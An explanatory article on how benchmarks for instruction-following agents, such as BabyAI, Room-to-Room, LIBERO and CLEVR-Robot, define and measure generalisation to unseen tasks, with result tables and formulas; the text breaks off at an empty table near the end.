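# How benchmarks for instruction-following agents test unseen tasks in navigation, object manipulation and strategy games

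## What counts as an unseen task

An instruction-following agent is a program that receives observations of a simulated or physical world and an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the box", then picks actions until it has carried out the instruction or run out of time. The observations can be camera images, a map of a grid or the state of a game, and the actions can be steps down a corridor, movements of a robot arm or orders to an army. Francis, Kitamura and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning*, call such an agent embodied because it moves through an environment and interacts with it. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which fix the worlds, the instructions and the conditions for success. The usual score is the success rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent meets the goal condition.

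Language is a good way to direct an agent because words can be recombined. Someone who knows "red torch" and "pillar" can understand "red pillar" without being taught it. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues list this first among the advantages of language over images or coordinates for setting goals in *Embodied Multimodal Multitask Learning*. A benchmark can show whether an agent has this ability only if some of its test tasks are new, and the definition of "new" varies considerably between papers.

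Agents learn mainly through reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward over time. In instruction-following tasks the reward is often sparse, with the agent receiving nothing until it reaches the goal and then 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) defines imitation learning as learning from recorded behaviour, optimal or not, without observing a reward. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's next action. Many systems start with imitation learning and then use reinforcement learning. The word *supervision* covers both rewards for completing a task and demonstrations of it.

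### Goals as part of the reward

A standard reinforcement learning problem has states $s$, actions $a$, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward $R(s,a)$. For an agent that follows instructions, the reward also depends on a goal $g$, such as having the red ball next to the box. The reward $R(s,a,g)$ is 1 when action $a$ in state $s$ achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent sees an instruction $\ell$ that expresses $g$, but not $g$ itself, and must use a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, \ell)$ for every goal.

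Training uses goals from a set $G_{\text{train}}$ and the test uses goals from a set $G_{\text{test}}$. The quantity of interest is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G_{\text{test}}}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t, g)\Big],$$

which is just the success rate if each episode stops at the first success. For an agent that learns by imitation, $G_{\text{train}}$ is the set of goals that the demonstrations cover. A task is unseen when its goal lies in $G_{\text{test}}$ and outside $G_{\text{train}}$. If the two sets coincide, the benchmark has no unseen tasks, however different the test rooms look.

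*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version. Each episode has a context $c$ that stays fixed throughout and determines the reward, starting state, physics and visual appearance. A benchmark designer picks a set of training contexts and a set of test contexts, and a zero-shot test allows no further training on the test contexts. For instructions, it helps to write $c = (g, x)$, where $g$ is the goal and $x$ is everything else (map, object positions, lighting). A benchmark has unseen tasks only if it holds out values of $g$, because holding out values of $x$ gives only new layouts or buildings.

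Kirk and colleagues also define a generalisation gap, which is the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts. The gap is a useful addition to the test score, but it is misleading alone because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

Of the 55 environments surveyed, 42 vary the starting state and 20 vary the reward, but none varies the reward alone. Rearranging or repainting objects takes less design work than inventing new goals and a way to tell the agent about them.

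### The comparison of 2020

Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020), in *Ask Your Humans*, built a crafting game with 35 tasks for which the agent never got a reward in training, and set it beside four earlier environments:

| Environment | Language | Dataset size | What the agent does | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Synthetic | – | Moves around a grid and places objects | No |
| HAL/CLEVR | Synthetic | – | Sorts and arranges objects | ~ |
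| Room-to-Room | Natural | 10,800 views | Finds its way by sight and written directions | Yes |
| MiniRTS | Natural | 5,392 games | Plays a real-time strategy game | No |
| Chen and colleagues' crafting game | Natural | 6,322 games | Crafts items out of simpler ones | Yes |

BabyAI is a grid world. HAL is a learning method that its inventors ran on scenes of simple coloured shapes, in the style of the image dataset CLEVR. In Room-to-Room the agent follows directions through photographed homes, and in MiniRTS it commands troops. Chen and colleagues give no size for the datasets whose language is written by a program, so those entries have dashes. The tilde marks an evaluation limited to one setting.

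Their caption defines unseen tasks as "tasks/environments which the agent has never received supervised reward for" and excludes new configurations of a rewarded task. Without this exclusion, every new layout in BabyAI would count as an unseen task, and BabyAI can generate a random one each episode.

The table puts "tasks" and "environments" in a single column, separated by a slash, so a reader cannot tell which kind of novelty a Yes refers to. Room-to-Room gets a Yes because its test buildings are absent from training, although the kind of request (walk this route, stop at the end) is the same. In the crafting game, the agent has to make a new item, but on the same small grid with the objects shuffled.

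The word "reward" is also a problem. Chen and colleagues note that the MiniRTS work used only behavioural cloning, so its agents never received a reward. Read literally, that makes every task in MiniRTS unseen, yet the table has a No. The literal reading also fails for the crafting game. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave the agent demonstrations of three tasks and withheld only the reward, and they classified the results as few-shot learning. In their zero-shot test, the agent had no demonstrations, instructions or rewards for the tasks in question. It is sensible to apply that standard to every row and count a task as unseen only if the agent had no supervision of any sort for it.

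Kirk and colleagues treat a benchmark as an environment plus an evaluation protocol, and on that view BabyAI's No describes its protocol. They list both BabyAI and the crafting game as environments where the starting state and the reward vary, so a researcher could hold out goals in either. A different split of the same BabyAI grid world could therefore get a Yes.

The definition is also harder to apply to newer agents. A vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, usually starts from a model pretrained on web images and text, and often learns from a large pool of robot recordings before anyone fine-tunes it on a benchmark. Web text about balls and boxes is not supervision in the sense above, but a recording of a robot arm putting a ball next to a box is, even if it comes from another laboratory. If the pool of recordings is large enough,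 it becomes hard to tell which tasks the agent has never practised. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by describing tasks that are scarce in fine-tuning but may have appeared in pretraining.

### One instruction, several kinds of novelty

Suppose an agent has trained on the instruction "put the red ball next to the box", and at test time the ball and the box are in different places. The agent may need a different path, but it has practised the goal, so only the configuration is new. When a random seed generates the whole world and researchers control only the seed, they can't design a more targeted test. Kirk and colleagues think that holding out some seeds from the full range tests for little beyond memorisation.

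Rewording an instruction without changing its goal doesn't create an unseen task. For example, an agent trained on "put the red ball next to the box" can fail at "set the crimson ball beside the box", which has the same goal, because it doesn't know a synonym such as "crimson".

Suppose that training covered "put the blue ball next to the box" and "pick up the red key", but no instruction involved a red ball. An instruction about a red ball would then count as an unseen task of the mildest kind, because the goal condition is new even though every word is familiar. A split designed to produce such tasks is a systematic split. Kirk and colleagues call the general pattern combinatorial interpolation. In their example, an agent trains with varying friction at fixed gravity and with varying gravity at fixed friction, and is then placed in a world where both differ from the usual. They rank this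 as easier than extrapolation, where a value never occurred in training.

For language, the counterpart of extrapolation is a new word. Chaplot and colleagues trained an agent to walk to objects and kept "red" and "pillar" out of all its training instructions. The same agent also learned to answer questions that contained these words, such as "What color is the tall pillar?". In the easier of their two settings, their model reached the right object in 86% of test episodes, compared with 33% for the best older design. The questions make the test fair because an agent with no source for the meaning of "pillar" could only guess, and its failure would reveal little about how it handles language.

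An agent can also receive a familiar instruction in a kitchen it has never entered, which makes the environment unseen but not necessarily the task. One could argue that a new environment in Room-to-Room does create a new task, since the agent was never rewarded for reaching that particular doorway. But this argument is too broad, because it would also make every new ball position a new task.

The last type of unseen task is a new kind of goal, such as "balance the red ball on the box" when nothing in training involved balancing. This is probably what most people picture when they hear that an agent has carried out a task it never trained on. Swapping one colour for another is a much smaller change but also fits the definition of an unseen task, so readers can't tell the two apart from a "Yes" in a table.

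Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, make these distinctions more exactly for robot arms. They define a task as a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a function that decides whether an episode succeeded. They then classify alterations to a base task by which of the policy's inputs and outputs change. An alteration is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. The possible combinations of these three types give seven categories, which they divide further into 22 axes.

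Gao and colleagues use the example "put carrot on plate". Rewording it as "put the orange object on the plate" is a purely semantic change. Moving the carrot is a visual and behavioural change. "Put carrot in sink" is a semantic and behavioural change, and swapping the carrot for a zucchini is all three. In these terms, an unseen task involves both semantic and behavioural change, because a new goal needs both a new instruction and new movements. Not every change of both kinds creates a new goal, though. Adding "quickly" to an instruction is also a semantic and behavioural change. Gao and colleagues use the word "task" more broadly. Their definition includes starting states, so moving the carrot is enough to make a new task.

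Experimental results support keeping the kinds apart. Gao and colleagues ran three open VLAs on a real robot through 4 base tasks and 55 altered versions, for a total of 885 trials, and checked whether models that did well on one axis also did well on another. The average correlation between axes was 0.84 within the visual category, 0.87 within the semantic-and-behavioural category, and 0.02 across categories. These coefficients are rough because they come from only three models, and the purely semantic axes did not correlate even with each other (−0.07). Still, a good score with new table colours did not predict a good score with new instructions. The models were mostly weak on semantic changes, even though they contain language models.

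### Who writes the instructions

Synthetic language is generated by a program that fills templates or applies a small grammar to a limited vocabulary. Luketina and colleagues found it in most of the work they reviewed, because it makes data easy to obtain and limits the difficulty of the problem. Human instructions were uncommon in that work because reinforcement learning needs many episodes and people write slowly. Natural language is what people write or say in their own words. For example, workers who annotated the crafting game wrote "Chop down the tree to get its wood", "Mine the wood" and "Get eht pickaxe".

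When instructions come from a grammar, a researcher can list every possible instruction, remove one combination from training and be sure that it is absent from the training data. Instructions written by people often use new wording, which is closer to how anyone would really use such an agent, but it is harder to establish which goals the training data already cover. Chen and colleagues object to templates because a simulator that writes its own instructions supplies virtually unlimited training data, whereas real instructions are limited.

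The size column in the paper's table does not help much with that comparison because it counts views for Room-to-Room, counts games for the other two, and has no entry for synthetic language. A view is a spot where someone photographed the inside of a building, so the number of views does not indicate the number of sentences. A game can contain many instructions. For the crafting game, the body of the paper gives 5,601 games (the table has 6,322), 35,901 instructions and 166,714 state-action pairs, so there are about thirty times as many pairs as games. Robot-arm benchmarks usually count demonstrations, and one sentence may apply to dozens of them.

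### An agent that ignores the instruction

A test measures language understanding only if an agent that ignores the instruction fails it, so each benchmark needs a run with such an agent. For example, if a room contains only one red ball and one box, an agent that habitually pushes balls towards boxes will pass the test even without the instruction.

In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested how much a navigation agent relies on its instructions and images. They trained versions of the published Room-to-Room agent with the instruction, the images or both replaced by zeros. In familiar buildings, the complete agent succeeded in 38.6% of episodes and the agent without instructions in 30.6%, so about four fifths of the score required no language. In unseen buildings, the figures were 21.8% and 13.3%, while a simple rule that picks a random direction and takes up to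 five steps forward scored 16.3%. When the agents saw only the correct path during training, the version without images outperformed the complete one in unseen buildings, by 22.1% to 19.6%. Thomason and colleagues recommend that all later work report results with language removed and with vision removed.

Some benchmarks do well on this control, in which agents are run without language or without images. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of household chores, includes both runs. The agent without language met some of a task's conditions by handling objects familiar from training, but completing the tasks required both inputs. In the easier setting of Chaplot and colleagues, the agent that saw only images found the right object about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected from guessing among the five objects in the room.

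LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, does much worse. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a VLA on it with every instruction masked. Fang and colleagues took finished models and removed the instruction only at test time. The table has the success rates (%) on LIBERO's four suites, with OpenVLA-OFT as the example from Fang and colleagues:

| Suite | Lian and colleagues: with instructions | Trained without them | Fang and colleagues: with instructions | Removed at test |
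|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 97.6 | 83.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 94.5 | 85.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 97.9 | 10.0 |

In the first three suites each scene belongs to one task, so the scene gives the task away. In Goal several tasks share a scene, and only the sentence tells them apart. Lian and colleagues put the point as an inequality. With $v$ for what the agent sees,

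$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

Once the scene is known, the information that the instruction and the action share cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If the scene alone determines the instruction, that uncertainty is zero. The shared information is then also zero, and the training data contain nothing from which a model could learn to use the instruction.

The two versions of the control measure slightly different things. Training without instructions shows how well an agent can do on the benchmark without them. Removing them from a finished model shows how much that model relies on them, but some of the drop may occur because an empty instruction is an unusual input. This probably contributed to the result for π0, another VLA in the same experiment, whose average fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. That result does not show that LIBERO requires language. *Stable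 Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", and a modified π0 still scores 96.2% on Object, though only 5.4% on Goal.

A stricter test keeps the scene the same and changes the instruction. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new, feasible tasks for LIBERO scenes. When asked to do a new task, OpenVLA-OFT did it in 0.4% of trials and did the old training task in 78.6%, averaged over four suites. For π0.5, the best of the three models they compared, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Some of these failures surely come from lack of skill with unfamiliar objects. But when they removed the old task's object from the scene in one suite, without changing the instructions, the models' average success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%.

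## BabyAI, a grid world with instructions generated from a grammar

BabyAI is a collection of instruction-following tasks in a two-dimensional grid world. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built it to measure how much teaching an agent needs before it can follow a small language. They hoped that a person could one day do the teaching, but learning methods at the time needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations, far more than a person would give, so they used a program as the teacher. Another program writes the instructions.

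### The world, the levels and the bot

Each cell of the grid is empty or holds one thing, such as a wall, a door, a key, a ball or a box, in one of six colours. The small levels have a single room of 6 by 6 cells, and the large ones join nine such rooms into a maze. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up, drop it, toggle a door, or declare that it is done. It sees a square of 7 by 7 cells in the direction it faces, except for cells hidden by walls or closed doors. For each visible cell it receives three integers, which give the type of object, its colour and whether a door is open, closed or locked, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise objects from pixels. This simple design also lets the simulator run at over 3,000 frames per second on a laptop.

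BabyAI has 19 levels, each a distribution of missions. A mission consists of an instruction and a starting state. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built the levels from 13 skills, such as crossing a maze, moving obstacles out of the way or understanding "pick up". In the easiest level, GoToObj, the agent has to reach the only object in the room, which takes no understanding of language. By the paper's list of skills, three more levels need none either (in GoToRedBall, for example, the target is always the red ball). An agent that ignores its instructions could therefore score perfectly on 4 of the 19 levels. GoToLocal adds other objects to the room, so the agent needs the instruction to identify the right one. The hardest level, BossLevel, uses all 13 skills. Its instructions can combine several requests and leave steps out, so an agent told to open a door may first have to work out that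 it needs a key of the same colour and find it.

A program called the verifier decides whether the agent has done what the instruction asked. If the instruction is "go to a red door", any red door will do. The agent gets no reward until it completes the whole mission, and then gets

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{n}{n_{\max}},$$

where $n$ is the number of steps it took and $n_{\max}$ is the step limit for that mission.

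The demonstrations come from a hand-written bot that can solve every level. The bot receives each instruction already parsed into a tree, so it doesn't need to read English. It keeps a stack of subgoals, such as exploring the maze or going next to the grey key. When it meets a locked door, it adds finding the key to the top of the stack, then returns to its previous subgoal once it has the key. It plans using only cells it has already seen, to avoid using information that an agent in the same position would lack.

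### How a small grammar gives 10<sup>19</sup> instructions

BabyAI's instructions are written in Baby Language, which has only 31 words. The number of possible instructions is still enormous, and it is easy to calculate from the grammar.

An object description consists of an article ("the" or "a"), an optional colour, an object type, and an optional location such as "on your left" or "behind you". There are two articles, seven choices of colour (six colours or none) and five of location (four phrases or none), which gives $2 \times 7 \times 5 = 70$ descriptions for each object type. The four types (door, ball, box and key) give 280 descriptions, of which 210 describe objects other than doors.

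A clause is a single request. The agent can be told to go to any object (280 clauses), pick up anything but a door (210), open a door (70), or put anything but a door next to any object ($210 \times 280 = 58{,}800$). The total is

$$280 + 210 + 70 + 58{,}800 = 59{,}360.$$

About 99% of these are "put" clauses, because only they mention two objects. The next rule allows either one clause or two clauses with "and" between them, which gives

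$$N = 59{,}360 + 59{,}360^2 \approx 3.52 \times 10^9$$

one-part sentences. A full instruction is one such part, or two of them in either of the forms "A, then B" and "B after you A":

$$N + 2N^2 \approx 2.48 \times 10^{19}.$$

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report this figure, which counts strings. The number of goals is smaller because different strings can describe the same goal. "A, then B" and "B after you A" describe the same tasks in the same order, and swapping the two clauses around an "and" doesn't change the goal. Accounting for these two kinds of duplicates alone reduces the total by a factor of about eight, to roughly $3 \times 10^{18}$.

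The baseline agents trained on one million demonstrations per level, at most one for every 25 trillion possible instructions. Test instructions can still repeat training instructions, because most levels use only a small part of the grammar. SynthLoc, for example, uses all four verbs and location phrases but only one clause per instruction. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) restarted SynthLoc a million times and obtained just over 5,500 different instructions, some more than 4,000 times. A million demonstrations on a level like that cover nearly every instruction the generator produces.

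BossLevel is different because its instructions join clauses. Even if the generator used only 5,500 different clauses, it could link two of them with "then" or "after" in about 60 million ways, and three or four in far more. Most of the longer test sentences on the hardest levels therefore very probably did not appear in any demonstration.

### What the original experiments measured

The baseline is a neural network that learns by imitating the bot. One part encodes the instruction, and a technique called FiLM uses the result to adjust how the network processes the agent's view. A memory carries information from step to step. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues trained a separate network on each level, tested it on 512 validation episodes and reported the best success rate it reached. For six of the simpler levels, they also estimated how many demonstrations, or how many episodes of reinforcement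 learning, an agent needs to reach 99%. The table has nine of the 19 levels, with the last two columns in thousands:

| Level | Success with 1 million demonstrations (%) | Demonstrations to reach 99% | Reinforcement-learning episodes to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | 100 | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 |
| GoToRedBall | 100 | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | 99.8 | 148–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | 99.4 | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
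| PutNextLocal | 99.2 | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo (maze) | 99.4 | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |
| SynthSeq | 87.7 | – | – |
| GoToImpUnlock | 87.2 | – | – |
| BossLevel | 77.0 | – | – |

These results are from 2018. The BossLevel figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, given 512 episodes, and is slightly inflated because it is the best result chosen during training.

Results on GoToImpUnlock suggest that long sentences are only part of the reason for the low score on BossLevel. GoToImpUnlock uses only simple "go to" instructions. It is hard because the agent must find keys for locked doors that the instruction doesn't mention, and the bot's demonstrations average 110 steps. The agent scored 87.2% there, compared with 95.4% on GoToSeq, where it has to follow several "go to" requests in sequence.

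BabyAI was built to measure how much training an agent needs, which the last two columns report. In GoToLocal, an agent only has to walk to a named object in one small room, yet learning this takes at least 148,000 demonstrations, or about a million episodes of trial and error. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a human could realistically teach an agent.

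They also tried several ways to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Training first on GoToLocal cut the number for PickupLoc from 204,000–241,000 to 71,000–89,000. But training first on GoToObjMaze, which teaches an agent to cross a maze without language, did not help with the maze level GoTo and may have made it slower to learn. It also worked well to give the agent new demonstrations only of missions it had failed, and on GoToRedBallGrey fewer than 2,000 were enough.

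None of this tests transfer to new tasks, since the training and validation missions come from the same generator and the experimenters didn't hold any verb, colour or combination out of training. On a strict reading, a BossLevel instruction whose four clauses never occurred together in a demonstration is an unseen task, because its goal is new. However, the 77% covers all test episodes, so it doesn't show how well the agent does on such instructions. The agent has also practised the separate clauses many times. The "No" for BabyAI in the 2020 table therefore fairly describes how its makers used it.

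### Later versions with something held out

Several groups have since kept some material out of training, though they did not all hold out tasks.

*BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds coloured floor tiles with special effects. For example, a trap ends the episode without a reward, and another tile sends the agent backwards when it tries to go forwards. The colours change from episode to episode, and the agent gets a short text describing the effect of each colour. Training leaves out some pairings of colour and effect, while the test allows all of them. The agent therefore has to understand new combinations of familiar words about the floor, but its goal, such as reaching the red ball, stays the same. By the definition used here, the test has new configurations but no unseen tasks.

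The scores also show why it helps to run an agent without the text. On the easier level, a network using FiLM fell from 98.6% success in training to 85.5% in the test, and Cao and colleagues suspect this was because it had memorised whole sentences. Their own design, which matches each sentence to the tiles it describes, fell from 97.5% to 94.2%. But an agent that never saw the descriptions fell from 95.8% to 93.7%, so reading them was hardly necessary. The descriptions were more useful on a harder level, where the agent had to put one object next to another. Cao and colleagues' design scored 65.4% in training and 68.3% in the test on that level, compared with 46.1% and 52.1% without text. Both agents did better in the test than in training, so the new pairings can't have made the test much harder.

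McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Is Feedback All You Need?*, held out some goals from training. Their agents trained on instructions about yellow objects and about boxes, but never had to go to, pick up or move a yellow box. They were also never told to put an object next to a blue ball. This systematic split produces the mildest kind of unseen task. The study tested whether written feedback helps, such as a message that the agent has completed part of its task or tried something impossible. Training with feedback improved generalisation, even when the agent received none in the test. The overall score averages results on the held-out goals with results on other changes, including smaller rooms and a new starting corner. That average could improve because agents handle new layouts better, so the separate results for each change are more informative about unseen tasks.

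Xie and colleagues split the roughly 5,500 instructions of SynthLoc directly. They used 3,325 of them for training, about 60%, and kept the rest for the test. The training data were 125,000 recorded episodes, of which the bot produced 50,000, a trained agent another 50,000, and an agent acting at random the remainder. DAIL, their method, learns from such recordings without further practice. It predicts the whole range of rewards that an action might lead to instead of only the average, and it also learns to match each recording to its instruction. The table compares its success rates (%) with those of behavioural cloning:

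| Type of instruction | Cloning, trained | Cloning, held out | DAIL, trained | DAIL, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 96.9 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Go to | 91.8 | 90.3 | 96.5 | 91.3 |
| Pick up | 85.6 | 78.4 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| Put next to | 27.6 | 27.4 | 57.9 | 49.1 |
| All | 79.1 | 74.1 | 89.2 | 81.7 |

DAIL's score drops 7.5 points on held-out instructions and cloning's drops 5.0, but DAIL still scores clearly higher on them, so ranking the methods by the size of the drop alone would be wrong. On "put next to" tasks, cloning scores almost the same on trained and held-out instructions because it mostly fails at both. The type of task affects scores far more here than whether the instruction is new.

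Most of these held-out instructions are probably very similar to trained ones. Xie and colleagues treat every distinct instruction as a distinct task, so "go to a red ball" could be in training and "go to the red ball" in the test. They also split the data by whole instruction rather than by word combination, so a pair such as "yellow box" can occur in both training and test. The 81.7% is a good measure of how an agent handles new instructions when it has trained on many similar ones, but a weaker measure of how it handles combinations that were entirely absent from training.

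Researchers who want to build a stricter split can start from existing data. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) describes an open-source library of reinforcement-learning datasets, which by November 2026 included 170 for BabyAI. Each has 1,000 episodes generated by the bot, and each level comes in two versions, one with the usual partial view and one where the agent sees the whole grid. Every observation includes the instruction, and users can filter episodes by any property, so removing all episodes about yellow boxes would be simple. The scripts and random seeds are also public, so researchers can regenerate the data or produce more. They will often need more, since 1,000 episodes is less than a hundredth of what the 2018 agent needed for GoToLocal. The paper reports baseline scores for the robotics datasets but not for BabyAI.

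### A language model in the grid world

The 2018 agents had to learn English from scratch while learning to act. McCallum and colleagues and Xie and colleagues gave their agents pretrained text encoders, but the agents still learned to choose actions from scratch. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Carta, Romac and colleagues started instead from Flan-T5, a 780-million-parameter language model. They made a text version of the grid world, BabyAI-Text, which describes what is in view and how many steps away it is. At each step, the model computes how likely each of the six possible actions is as a continuation of the text, and the agent picks an action according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model.

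On a mixture of tasks in a single room, the model reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps. Without pretraining, the same architecture was still below 0.2 after 1.5 million steps. The original type of BabyAI agent, which received the grid as integers rather than text, had almost reached 0.4 by then.

Carta and colleagues then tested the agent on new words without further training. Nouns such as "tree" did not affect its success, but invented names such as "faze dax" reduced it by 13%. These tasks are technically unseen but easy, because the description of the room uses the same words as the instruction. The agent can find the matching phrase and walk there without knowing what a faze dax is. The test by Chaplot and colleagues was considerably harder, because an agent had to connect the word "pillar" with something it saw.

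The model did much worse on a new combination of familiar requests. After training on "pick up A" and "pick up A then go to B", it was asked to pick up one object and then another. It succeeded in 12% of episodes, compared with 7% for Flan-T5 before training and 5% for random actions. The low score partly reflects the model's failure to learn the two-step tasks properly in training. When Carta and colleagues replaced the names of the actions with synonyms ("move ahead" for "go forward"), success also fell to 12%, a drop of 87%. In French, the model succeeded on the simplest task 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions. Flan-T5 is much smaller than the language models of 2026, so these results don't show how well a current model would do in BabyAI.

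### Instructions written by people

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, but it matters to anyone who wants to use such an agent. Marzoev, Madden and colleagues (2020), in *Unnatural Language Processing*, collected about 5,000 human instructions for SynthLoc. Crowd workers watched videos of an agent carrying out a task, without seeing the original instruction, and wrote what they would tell a robot to make it do the same. For "put a yellow box next to a gray door", one worker wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door".

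An agent trained on a million demonstrations with synthetic language succeeded on 56% of the human instructions. Fine-tuning it on 2,048 human examples raised its score only to 59%. The 2018 baseline, which has the same design, reached 97.9% on this level with synthetic instructions.

Marzoev and colleagues did better by leaving the agent alone and translating the instruction. For a human sentence $x$, their method looks for the sentence $\tilde{x}$ in the synthetic language $\tilde{X}$ that is closest in meaning,

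$$\pi(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{X}} \; \delta\big(e(x),\, e(\tilde{x})\big),$$

and passes that to the agent. Here $e$ turns a sentence into a vector using BERT, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, and $\delta$ measures the distance between two vectors. To avoid comparing every possible sentence, the search follows the grammar, choosing first the general form ("put … next to …") and then the details. This gave 59% without any human training examples. The method sometimes confused a red ball and a yellow door with a yellow ball and a red door, so they added a second score that compares the noun phrases one by one, which brought the result to 63%.

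Some of the remaining errors are probably not the agent's fault. "The top door" makes sense to a person watching a video, but Baby Language has no word for "top", and the agent sees the world from its own position.

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020) studies the same question in a simulated 3D room and also measures how well people do. In one task, the agent has to put one of three objects on a bed or a tray. Its training instructions had the form "Put a mug on the tray" and used 19 different words. The instructions written by people used 180, and included spelling mistakes and misidentified objects.

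All the agents succeeded at least 97% of the time with the training instructions. With human instructions, an agent that learned its vocabulary from scratch fell to 36%, compared with 17% for chance. The best agent reached 70%. It used BERT to encode the instruction and had also trained with artificial typing errors, in which each letter had a 1% probability of changing to a neighbouring letter on the keyboard.

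Both the typing errors and BERT were important. The same agent scored 43% without the typing errors, and the best agent without BERT scored 56%. BERT mattered most for synonyms. When Hill and colleagues replaced both nouns in the training instructions with synonyms, the agent that had learned its words from scratch succeeded in 3% of episodes and the best agent in 70%. But in Marzoev and colleagues' experiment, feeding BERT's word representations straight into the agent lowered the score from 56% to 54%. They suspected that the agent had overfitted to the few words in its training instructions. A pretrained language model evidently makes an agent robust to human wording only if the training also stops the agent from relying on the exact form of the templates.

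Five people who took the agent's place and followed the same kind of human instructions succeeded 69% of the time. Some instructions were ambiguous, such as a request to put "a toy" on the bed when any of the objects could be a toy. The best agent may therefore be close to the highest score possible on the test, although five people playing twenty episodes give only a rough estimate.

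## Arranging objects in CLEVR-style scenes with word combinations held out

The environment listed as HAL/CLEVR in the 2020 table grew out of CLEVR, a dataset of questions about computer-generated images that Johnson and colleagues built in 2016. The images show simple objects in various shapes, colours, sizes and materials, and a program writes the questions, such as "What material is the big ball?". Earlier datasets used questions written by people, but some answers were so common that scores were hard to interpret, as Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues explain in *CLOSURE* (2019). Each CLEVR question also comes with a short program that computes the answer from a list of the objects in the scene.

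In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Jiang, Gu and colleagues adapted CLEVR's language generator and connected it to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the resulting environment, CLEVR-Robot, questions serve as instructions. Given "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", the agent has to push objects until the answer is yes. The program that answers the question also checks whether the agent has succeeded.

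The standard version has five balls, coloured cyan, purple, green, blue and red. The agent can jump to any ball and push it in one of eight directions, which gives 40 possible actions. It receives either the positions of the balls or an image. With an image it has 800 actions, because it chooses one of 100 places to push from and one of the eight directions. Every instruction describes where one object is relative to another (left, right, in front or behind). Jiang and colleagues generated 600 instructions from a vocabulary of 50, then expanded them to more than 10,000 with synonyms and paraphrases. The agent produces its own episodes by trial and error, so there is no fixed set.

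### How HAL trains on accidental successes

Hierarchical Abstraction with Language (HAL) uses two policies. The high-level policy $\pi_{\text{high}}(\ell \mid s)$ picks an instruction $\ell$ based on the scene $s$. The low-level policy $\pi_{\text{low}}(a \mid s, \ell)$ then chooses pushes for five steps to carry it out, after which the high-level policy picks again. In the standard version, the high-level policy picks from 80 instructions, just enough to name every ordered pair of the five balls in each of four directions ($5 \times 4 \times 4$). The low-level policy is trained first, on its own, so several high-level policies can use it without retraining it.

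Write $\Psi(s,\ell) = 1$ if the statement $\ell$ is true in scene $s$, and 0 otherwise. The low-level policy gets a reward of 1 only when its push makes the statement true:

$$r_t = \Psi(s_{t+1}, \ell)\,\big(1 - \Psi(s_t, \ell)\big).$$

This reward is very sparse. An agent that pushes at random completes about 0.2 instructions per 100-step episode, so it has little to learn from.

Jiang and colleagues' solution is hindsight instruction relabelling. Suppose the instruction is to get the red ball behind the blue one, but the agent pushes the green ball to the left of the cyan one. The push earns nothing for the original instruction, but it would have been right for a different one. After each push, the method therefore collects all the statements that have just become true,

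$$V_t = \{\ell : \Psi(s_t, \ell) = 0,\ \Psi(s_{t+1}, \ell) = 1\},$$

and for each of them stores a copy of the push in the agent's training memory, with that statement as the instruction and a reward of 1. It also stores four copies labelled with statements that came true later in the episode, with a discounted reward, so that earlier pushes get some credit for preparing the scene. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, an older technique that relabels episodes with the positions an agent reached. Using sentences is more flexible because a sentence leaves out whatever doesn't matter, such as where the purple ball ended up.

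### The "red" split

Jiang and colleagues tested generalisation by splitting the 600 instructions in two ways. The random split used 70% for training and 30% for testing. In the systematic split, every test instruction had the word "red" in its first half, while training instructions could have it only in their second half.

They compared HAL's low-level policy with a version that received each sentence as a non-compositional code. A separate network had compressed the sentences into vectors from which it could recover every word, so the code contained the same information, but nothing forced it to represent "red" in the same way each time. The table has the average number of instructions completed per episode:

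| Agent | Random split: training | Random split: test | "Red" split: training | "Red" split: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
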